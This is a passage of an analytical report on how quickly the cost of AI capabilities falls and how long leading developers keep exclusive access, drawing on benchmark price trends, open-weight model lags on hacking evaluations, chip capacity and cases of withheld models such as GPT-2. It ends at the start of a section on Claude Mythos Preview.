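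AI is therefore unlikely to be expensive for long at ordinary office work, and may never be, because a model that can do the work at all will probably do it for less than a person's wage. The abilities most likely to be expensive at first are those at the edge of what any model can do, where a developer has to pay for thousands of attempts or weeks of reasoning to get one result. Examples are proving a famous conjecture or finding a new way to break into a well-defended network, where many attempts are useful because a computer can often check whether one has worked. If nobody has ever solved a problem, there is no human wage for solving it to compare with, and a buyer may be willing to pay a hundred times what an expert's time would cost.

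This result weakens the hope that high prices will allow more time for oversight. High prices would help most against a sudden flood of AI workers, but AI already looks cheap for ordinary work. Finding a new way into a network may well be expensive, but an attacker has to pay for it only once.

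## How fast does a given AI capability get cheaper?

High running costs limit the use of an AI capability only until those costs fall. On the tests researchers have tracked since 2023, the price of reaching a given score has usually dropped by a factor of five to ten a year, and much faster for short periods.

### Measuring the fall

Researchers pick a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), usually the score of a well-known model. At each later date, they look for the cheapest model that scores at least as well. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and cost $37.50 per million tokens. Claude 3 Haiku matched that score a year later for $0.50, and in December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 beat it for $0.12.

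These prices come from a March 2025 study by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch fitted a trend line to the record-low prices for reaching each target score on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4's science score fell 40-fold a year, and the rate across all targets ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

The 900-fold figure matches the trend in the price of equaling GPT-4o's score on the same science questions. That trend rests on only four models, released within seven months. In that time the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, and the same pace over a full year would produce a drop of roughly 900-fold. The slowest declines, about 9-fold a year, were for matching the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and those records cover about a year and a half. Epoch doubted that the fastest declines would last.

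Epoch compared prices per token, but a customer pays for a finished task:

cost of a task = (tokens read × input price) + (tokens written × output price).

The price per token and the cost per task can move in opposite directions. Reasoning models generate many tokens of working before they answer, so a task can be expensive even when the price per token is low. Conversely, OpenAI charged 40% more per token for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 than for GPT-5.1, but argued that the new model needed fewer tokens for complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*.

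Gundlach and colleagues therefore worked out what each model cost to run through a whole benchmark. They took token counts from Epoch's test runs and multiplied them by the lowest prices on sale, which they recovered from archived web pages. They then fitted

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · *t*,

where *t* is time in years and logit(score) is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to get. β₂ gives the yearly change in cost for a model of the same score.

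Their main estimate, that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. When they included every model, the fall was little more than half as large. The evidence is strongest for science questions, where they had 93 models. They had only 19 for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the margin of error there includes no fall at all.

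Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to the token counts and partly to a later starting date and a much larger number of models. Other per-task estimates also vary widely. Erol and colleagues, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, found annual cost declines of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. On a set of 19 unusual machine-learning programming tasks, the cost of achieving a given score halved about every two months from mid-2023 to mid-2025, a fall of roughly 60-fold a year.

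Epoch AI returned to the question in February 2026 with an example from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of them. GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million that December, but its tokens cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell threefold rather than ninefold. A threefold drop in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold drop per year.

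On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-5.6 range, by 80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, OpenAI said that Luna matched the leading models of a year earlier and did a task for about 6 cents that had cost a dollar on those models. This fall of about 17-fold in a year is the newest figure, but OpenAI was announcing a price cut and had a strong incentive to choose a flattering comparison.

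| Estimate | What stays fixed | What falls | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Scores on six benchmarks | Price per token | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025 | Scores in science, mathematics and programming | Cost of running the whole test | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | About 27% on FrontierMath | Cost of running the whole test | About 5-fold |
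| OpenAI, July 2026 | Performance of the leading models a year earlier | Cost per task | About 17-fold |

### The cost of training an equal model

A rival that wants its own model, rather than access to someone else's, has to pay to train it. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level is also falling, but estimates of the rate range from 3-fold to about 60-fold a year.

The 3-fold figure dates from 2024 and covers 2012 to 2023. It counts only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The higher figures cover 2023 to 2025 and compare finished models. They track the least computing used to produce any model that reached a given average score on ten benchmarks. The computing needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year across score levels, and by a weighted average of 57-fold. Results for individual score levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold,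 because some of the trends are based on a few models released months apart.

Finished models improve faster partly because developers have got better at the later stages of training. They can also train a small model cheaply on a large model's answers, but the small model's training cost doesn't include the cost of building the large one. Some of the later models may also have trained on material close to the test questions.

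Reasoning complicates the comparison further, because a model can make up for less training by using more computing on each answer. Companies also rarely publish how much computing they used, so the record for a score level may start with an inefficient model simply because the figures for more efficient ones are unknown. That would make the later fall in computing look bigger than it was.

The computing needed to match an existing model falls by perhaps 10- to 20-fold a year, which seems a reasonable middle estimate with a very wide margin. The 3-fold figure is a better guide to how fast a developer can advance without a stronger model to learn from. Because chips also get cheaper, the cost in dollars falls a little faster than the amount of computing.

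### What makes it cheaper

Better chips account for only a small part of the fall in price. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, a tenfold fall in price from chips alone would take almost six years. The gains were uneven, with performance per dollar barely changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

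**Smaller models.** The cost of each token depends mainly on how many parameters the chips must fetch and use. Distillation and mixture of experts both lower that number. A mixture of experts divides a model into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, which *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* counts as an 18-fold saving in computing.

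Developers can cut costs by training a model to reach the same answer with **shorter reasoning**. The FrontierMath example shows how much this can save. Epoch notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and its successor.

Engineers lower the cost of running a model by improving the serving software so that it does more each time the chips fetch the model's parameters from memory. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. AI has begun to do some of this engineering. OpenAI says it used GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, to speed up GPT-5.6, and that Sol found calculations the chips could do in advance, skip or run in parallel (quoted in Willison, 2026). If AI models keep finding savings like these, costs could fall faster than they have in the past.

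Competition can also lower prices without any technical progress, because sellers accept lower margins. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* dates a shift in the market to May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's input price and the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a model at $0.14 per million tokens. Early in 2025, DeepSeek sold a reasoning model for $0.55 per million tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. The study's test of when the market changed uses only 60 prices, so the exact month matters less than the size of these gaps.

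Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to separate technical progress from competition. Any company with suitable chips can host one, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. After also removing the effect of cheaper chips, they found that prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Combining that with Epoch's 49% for chips gives about 4.5-fold a year. An overall fall of 5- to 10-fold then leaves a factor of 1.1 to 2.2 for competition and anything else.

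An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues held the chips constant in a different way, by comparing what hosts charged in mid-2025 for old and new open models, all running on the hardware of that date. Prices for the same quality fell 3- to 12-fold for each year of difference in release date, depending on the method. They concluded that competition probably caused much of the 100- to 1,000-fold falls in the wider market. Competition can lower prices only until they reach cost, whereas better algorithms can keep lowering the cost itself.

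### From $4,560 to $1.88 a puzzle

The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-1, the set of puzzles on which OpenAI tested o3 in December 2024. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. AI had done badly at this for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024.

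ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI test, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on 100 puzzles that it had kept off the internet. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a score of 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize had paid people to solve ARC-AGI puzzles at about $5 each.

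Nobody outside OpenAI knew what the larger run had cost, because o3 had no price yet. ARC Prize at first published a cost only for the smaller setting. Willison (2024) gives it as $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. Multiplying by 172 gives roughly $2,900 per puzzle, close to the $3,000 that many people quoted at the time. *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported that ARC Prize recalculated in March 2025 with the prices of o1-pro, a much more expensive model, and that the estimate rose to about $30,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which lowered the estimate to $4,560.

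All three figures are for the same run of 5.7 billion tokens. Ord's comparison with human wages used the $30,000 estimate. At $4,560, the model still cost about 900 times as much as a person, and the smaller setting, at $26, cost five times as much.

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
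| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |

*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) gives the Gemini figures, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) gives those for the last two models. Within 11 months, an AI could match o3's lower score for a tenth of a person's fee, and within about 14 months, one could beat o3's higher score for well under half that fee.

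GPT-5.2 Pro was 390 times cheaper than the larger o3 run, but Vahdati and colleagues point out that this largely reflects fewer parallel attempts. The token counts support this. Each of o3's 1,024 attempts cost about $4.45, so GPT-5.2 Pro's total cost would have covered fewer than three. A buyer who only wants the puzzle solved still saves the money. But a developer can cut a thousand attempts only once, so another 390-fold fall the following year is unlikely.

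The comparison is fairer at the lower score, where the cost fell 53-fold in 11 months, from $26 to $0.49. Going from six attempts to one could explain at most a factor of six. That leaves about a ninefold fall from cheaper or shorter attempts, which is close to the general trend.

For part of this period, OpenAI didn't sell a model that matched the original performance. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model with less computing power available to it, and it scored 41% or 53% depending on the setting, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Someone looking only at a list of public models in mid-2025 couldn't have known that an AI had already reached 87.5%.

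By August 2026, cheap models had caught up with o3. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 Luna at 90.7% and Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B at 87.5%. Luna costs $1.20 per million tokens written, so even two attempts as long as o3's would cost about 13 cents. Cheap models also seem to be catching up on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think led it early in 2026 with 84.6%, at $13.62 a puzzle. In August, Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's cheaper range, got the same score.

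### Doubts about the trend

Epoch's warning that benchmarks overstate the abilities of distilled models applies to all these figures, and equal scores on one test can hide a large gap on another. On the ARC list, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8-27B both scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but Grok scored 67.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and Qwen only 42.4%. A developer can also build a model for one test. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 150 million parameters trained on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1. It solved 29.5% of the public puzzles for $0.0007 each, about an eleventh of what Luna's lowest setting would cost for a slightly higher score. The model can't write software, so its price isn't evidence of how fast programming ability gets cheaper.

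Small models are most likely to fall short on long, open-ended tasks such as breaking into a network, which are also the capabilities that worry people most. Epoch expects that models below some number of parameters will be too small to act as capable general agents, however well developers distil them. If so, the cost of these capabilities will fall more slowly once models reach that size. Gundlach and colleagues' results are consistent with such a minimum size. The cost of achieving the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold, perhaps because models at that level were already small. But the highest scores have the shortest records, and extrapolating a few months of rapid price cuts to a full year can exaggerate the rate.

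Prices can also fall faster than costs. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes Luna's price cut to efficiency gains. But Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that the cut came only three weeks after launch, while cheaper Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on American companies. OpenAI cut the price of the middle model in the range by 20% and left the price of the strongest unchanged. Engineering gains may differ between models, but such a large difference in price cuts suggests that OpenAI also reduced its margin where competition was strongest.

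The difference matters for oversight because a developer that runs a model for its own research pays the cost, not the price. The 4.5-fold yearly fall in cost from better algorithms and chips is therefore a better guide for that developer than the discounts its customers get. The market price matters for customers and for anyone who rents computing to run an open-weight model.

The newest models are still not cheap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a model through SWE-bench Verified rose by a factor of only 1.1 a year, but it reached thousands of dollars for some models. Epoch estimates that the cost of training frontier models is growing 3.5-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a version of the ARC-AGI test made of interactive games, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

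Even that bill depended on the software around the model. Astra scored 99.9% for $19,000 with a set-up that let it keep its earlier reasoning between requests. Competitors can also undercut a leading model quickly. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its overall index, at about a third of the cost. Claude Fable 5 had appeared on ARC Prize's list a month earlier.

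## How long might the costly period last for advanced AI?

If the first highly capable system costs ten times as much as the people it could replace, its price gap will probably last one to two years. If it costs less than they do, which is more likely for ordinary office work, there will be no price gap. The access gap has recently lasted from about four months to a year after a model's release. The costly period ends when either gap closes, because copies are then cheap or widely held, but the remaining gap can still limit some dangers.

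### The price gap

Let *R* be the system's starting cost divided by the benchmark cost, usually a skilled person's wage for the same work. Let *f* be the factor by which the cost of a fixed capability falls each year. After *T* years the ratio has dropped to *R*/*f*ᵀ, and the gap closes when it reaches 1, so

*T* = ln(*R*) / ln(*f*).

| Starting cost relative to a person (*R*) | Costs fall 10-fold a year | Costs fall 5-fold a year | Costs fall 3-fold a year |
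|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | No gap | No gap | No gap |
| 3 | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 17 months | 25 months |
| 100 | 24 months | 34 months | 50 months |

Making the system ten times more expensive, from *R* = 10 to *R* = 100, only doubles the wait. The 5-fold and 10-fold rates are the ends of Gundlach and colleagues' range for the yearly fall in market prices, and 3-fold a year is the part they attribute to better algorithms alone. A developer that runs its own model also gains from cheaper chips, so its costs fall about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, a system that starts at ten times the human cost falls to the human cost in about 18 months.

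*R* is the least reliable input. Nobody can measure it before the system exists, and even for agents already on sale, estimates range from about 3% of the human cost (Redwood) to nearly three times that cost (Ord's figure for o3 near its limit). *R* also depends on which worker's wage is the benchmark. An AI that costs $120 an hour costs the same as Ord's software engineer but eight times as much as a worker on $15 an hour. If AI costs fall fivefold a year, the price gap with the $15 worker closes in about 15 months.

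The value of *f* is also uncertain, and the formula assumes that it stays constant. OpenAI's o3 allows a rough test of the formula, because its cost can be compared with the roughly $5 a puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people. The smaller o3 run cost $26 a puzzle, so *R* was about 5, and the formula predicts a gap of 9 to 12 months at the market rates. Eleven months later, a model within a point of o3's score cost $0.49 a puzzle, so the prediction was about right or slightly too long. The larger run cost $4,560 a puzzle, about 900 times the human fee, and the formula predicts a gap of three to four years, but a model with a better score cost $1.88 a puzzle within about 14 months.

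The second prediction failed because the cost came from making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, and later models needed very few. When an ability is expensive because a developer is pushing a model beyond what it can normally do, it can become cheap as soon as a stronger model can do the same task easily.

Greenblatt's example gives an idea of how fast the cost could fall. In it, the AI's cost relative to a person's rises fourfold with each doubling of task length past the model's usual limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. At that rate, the ratio between the length of a task far longer than today's limit and the limit itself would fall to a tenth in a year, and the task's relative cost would fall to a hundredth. Greenblatt's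 figures are illustrative, so this is not a forecast, but together with the o3 result it suggests that the longest times in the table are too long for abilities that depend on repeated attempts.

### Who catches up, and how quickly

The access gap depends on how soon others can build or obtain the same capability. Pilz and colleagues consider three groups: large investors who spend heavily to advance the frontier, smaller companies with substantial budgets, and individuals or academics with very little money for computing. They assume that each group's spending stays constant, that all groups benefit equally from better chips and algorithms, and that each can use only the models it trains itself.

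Suppose a new ability, "Capability X", appears once a model's performance passes a certain level. Through the access effect, it then spreads from large investors to smaller companies and eventually to individuals. This can happen fast. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By the time individuals can afford Capability X, the performance effect has given large investors a new ability, perhaps a "Capability Y" that is also dangerous.

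The formula for the price gap also works here if *R* is the leader's training budget divided by the follower's. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls each year to about one-sixth of what it was the year before. If a leader spends $1 billion, that decline alone would let a company with $50 million match the result after 20 months, and a group with $1 million after almost four years.

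Real followers have been much quicker. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, DeepSeek's updated R1 model of May 2025 scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier. By Epoch's estimates, R1 took about an eighth as much computation to train. At a sixfold yearly gain, that reduction should have taken 14 months. This is only one pair of models, and outsiders had to estimate Anthropic's figure. But followers can also learn from leaders' published methods and train on their models' answers, which the three-group model doesn't allow for. Anyone who downloads a published model avoids the training cost altogether.

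The leaders have also been spending more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. This strengthens the performance effect but doesn't slow the spread of anything the leaders have already achieved. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders do slow the spread by developing better algorithms and keeping them private.

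A continuing lead is useful for defence because a large investor could use a stronger model, or more copies of an equally strong one, to find software flaws before attackers do. The lead shrinks if performance hits a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further gains hardly mattered. In some fields, a lead may not help defenders much. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that can't easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

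### How far open-weight models trail

Hacking is the best-measured dangerous ability. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It puts open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

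The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier at every difficulty level from novice to expert. The higher figure comes from simulated computer networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself. One attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so its final result was about the same as that of a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and it can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

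In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that the model's hacking ability matches that of Opus 4.6. It rated the model's overall ability on par with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Epoch AI, a research group, collects its estimates for other abilities in *Open-weight models*.

| Ability | Period or date of estimate | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
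|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Judging furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
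| General ability, on one consumer graphics card | August 2025 | A year or less | Epoch AI |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI's estimate for hacking fell, but Epoch's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's new range, and the two groups use different tests. About half a year is a fair summary for the largest open-weight models.

A capability can become openly available and much cheaper at the same time. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, released five months later, would have cost $0.28 at its advertised price. The saving was smaller for GLM-5.2, at $6.12 a task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

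Consumer hardware takes longer to catch up, but once it does, outsiders have almost no way to monitor use. According to a copy of Epoch AI's August 2025 analysis on the Longterm Wiki, a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any frontier capability will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

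A model that trails by half a year can still do serious damage. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before the fix reaches users, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an offline experiment in which GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next open-weight model, did this without human help. It built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, which has more than 200 million users, for about $1,000 each. Epoch could not get the same result with Chrome.

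### What equal scores leave out

Epoch's four-month figure for general ability uses a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark results to estimate the uncertainty in each model's score. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score raises the average lag to six months.

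Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this estimate may be too short. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public questions. Small models that fit on a gaming card are especially likely to have been tuned for particular benchmarks. Second, leading companies don't always release their best models, so the real frontier may be ahead of any model in the comparison.

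All these lags start at the closed model's release, so a company that tests or uses a model internally for four months before selling it adds four months to the access gap. That extra time mostly benefits the company's own staff, unless the company tells others about the model.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly, and the true lag may be shorter than it measured. Its simulated networks also had no human defenders, so success on them is weaker evidence that a model, open or closed, would succeed against a real company. A lag measured during steady progress may not apply to a sudden advance. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps of April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

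Allowing for all this, six to twelve months from release seems a reasonable estimate of how long outsiders will take to get a comparable capability in practice. The delay should be longer for extended, difficult tasks than for short ones.

### Chips limit the number of copies

A copy that costs less than a worker's wage still needs chips to run on. According to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

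Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold, while raw computing power, measured in calculations per second, rose 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster because newer chips have improved more at running models than at raw calculation speed.

Better algorithms multiply this growth. If they cut the computing needed for a fixed task threefold a year while capacity grows 4.6-fold, the same share of the world's chips can run about 14 times as many copies each year. In the earlier example, a developer could run 5,000 copies of a system that reasoned at great length. If its share of the world's chips stayed constant, the developer could run about 70,000 copies after one year and 950,000 after two. If both trends continued, even a system that started out scarce would not stay scarce for long.

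In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best current models, or billions using cheaper ones. At that scale, agents could work more hours than all American knowledge workers do. If a new system needed 100 times as much computing per copy as the best current models, the same chips could run between a few hundred thousand and a few million copies, and only if they ran nothing else. That would substantially limit how many AI workers could suddenly be added, but it would hardly restrict a developer that needed only a few thousand automated researchers.

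AI chip production depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory the chips use, and slow data-centre construction could further delay the chips' use. Sevilla (2026) argues in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A shortage lets chip owners charge more than their costs, so the price gap lasts longer for customers. A developer with its own chips can still run internal copies at cost, though it gives up what customers would have paid for the computing. Shortages may therefore slow a capability's spread through the economy more than its use inside the company that developed it, where outsiders can see the least.

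Chips are also unevenly distributed. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If a group in a country with few chips obtains a model that needs a lot of computing power, it can run only a few copies, although a few may be enough for a cyberattack.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems now do some of the research that makes AI better and cheaper, which could shorten the costly period. The most detailed outside study of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that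 AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Suppose the speed-up is real and also applies to running costs, which METR did not measure directly. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would turn a threefold yearly fall in cost into a ninefold one. With chips improving at their usual rate, costs would then fall about 13-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. For a developer, a system that starts at ten times the human cost would match that cost in 11 months instead of 18. If algorithmic progress were ten times as fast as before, this would take about ten weeks.

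Whether progress could get that fast depends on a feedback loop that Davidson (2026) breaks down in *Updates from METR report*. Better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. Davidson, who wrote Forethought's earlier analysis with Eth, thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure about the second step, because researchers also need chips for experiments. A twofold speed-up without a chip bottleneck rules out the strongest sceptical views, but a bottleneck could still appear later, and some new algorithms may work only in ever larger training runs. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but has moved only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards.

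Public test scores might reveal an acceleration, but not immediately. In Epoch AI's simulations, its index reliably detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months, which is much of an access gap that lasts only four to seven months. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, five points above the previous record and above the trend, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point.

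Faster research can also lengthen the access gap if only the leader benefits. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and the leader doubles its pace for a year while the follower doesn't. The leader makes two years of progress at the old rate, so at the end of that year the follower is 18 months behind where the leader is then. Measured lags haven't widened that much. Epoch's average lag for general ability rose only from three months to four, although the data differed slightly between the two periods. This may be because followers are speeding up too, or because leaders are keeping their best models out of the comparison.

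### Theft and distillation

Theft of a model's weights would close the access gap immediately, regardless of the trend in open-weight models. If the chance of theft were 2% a month, the chance over a year would be about one in five. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the true risk, so forecasts of the access gap based on measured lags leave out one of the most important ways the gap could end.

Distillation is slower, because a rival needs access to the stronger model's answers before it can train on them. It may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint evaluation by British and American government testers of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and set a new standard for open-weight models, but it was far behind the leading American models on offensive hacking and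 could not complete the hardest levels of a test of exploit development. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. For example, a developer might block requests for working attacks, so a rival would collect few examples of them. The access gap would then be longest for the abilities that developers guard most carefully, at least until a rival learned to train those abilities itself.

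### Several costly periods at once

Leading developers keep building new capabilities while older ones spread. In November 2026, the best public models METR measured could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. If this time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 86 hours six months later, when outsiders might obtain an open-weight model that can handle 27-hour tasks. By November 2027 it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

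The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Most of the tasks involve software, so the trend may not hold for other work.

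A system that starts at ten times the human cost and gets five times cheaper each year would take 17 months to become as cheap as a person. That is long enough for the tasks that frontier systems can complete to become more than 25 times as long. By then, the first system would be several generations out of date, and regulators would have to deal with many cheap copies of it and a few expensive copies of a much stronger system.

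The workload depends mainly on how often new capabilities appear. If each doubling of the time horizon brings one new capability that needs study and preparation, one arrives every 3.6 months. Three or four will then be in their costly period at any time if each stays costly for 12 months, and about seven if each stays costly for 25 months. A longer costly period gives people more time before each deadline, but it does not slow the arrival of new work. A single team that handled the capabilities one at a time would still have to finish each within 3.6 months to keep up.

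## What happened when AI developers held back a new capability?

A developer can prolong an access gap by withholding a model it could already sell. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, and Anthropic did it in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Both times, outsiders seem to have had a comparable model within about six months. The Mythos case is the better test of whether people use such a gap, because defenders had a specific task and public records show how much of it they finished.

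### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with paragraphs of fluent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so at first it published only a version with 124 million parameters, about a twelfth of the full model's 1.5 billion. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

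In August, before OpenAI released its own model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, published one of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Outsiders had gone without access to such a model for six months, and OpenAI protected very little by withholding its own for another two and a half.

OpenAI and its research partners used the nine months to test how convincing readers found the text and how well software could detect it. Their detector recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, which OpenAI thought too low to rely on by itself. In November the company reported it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't show whether the caution worked, because the model may have been too weak to be much use to a propagandist.

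The original GPT-2 training run cost about $43,000, which was never high enough to do much to stop others from reproducing the model. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, reproduced the full model for $672 in July 2024. Early in 2026, he spent about $73 to train a model that matched GPT-2's test score, though it has a different design and is not a copy. The cost of reaching that score thus fell about 590-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

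### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

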